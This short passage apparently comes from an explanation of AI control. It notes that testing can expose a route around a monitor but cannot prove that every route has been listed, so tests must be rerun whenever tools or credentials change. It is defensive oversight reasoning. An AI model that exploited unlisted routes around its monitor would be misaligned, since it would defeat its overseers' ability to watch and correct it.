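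Testing can reveal a route around the monitor, but it can't prove that the company has listed every route. The company also has to update the list and repeat the tests whenever somebody adds a tool or a password, because earlier results apply only to the old configuration.
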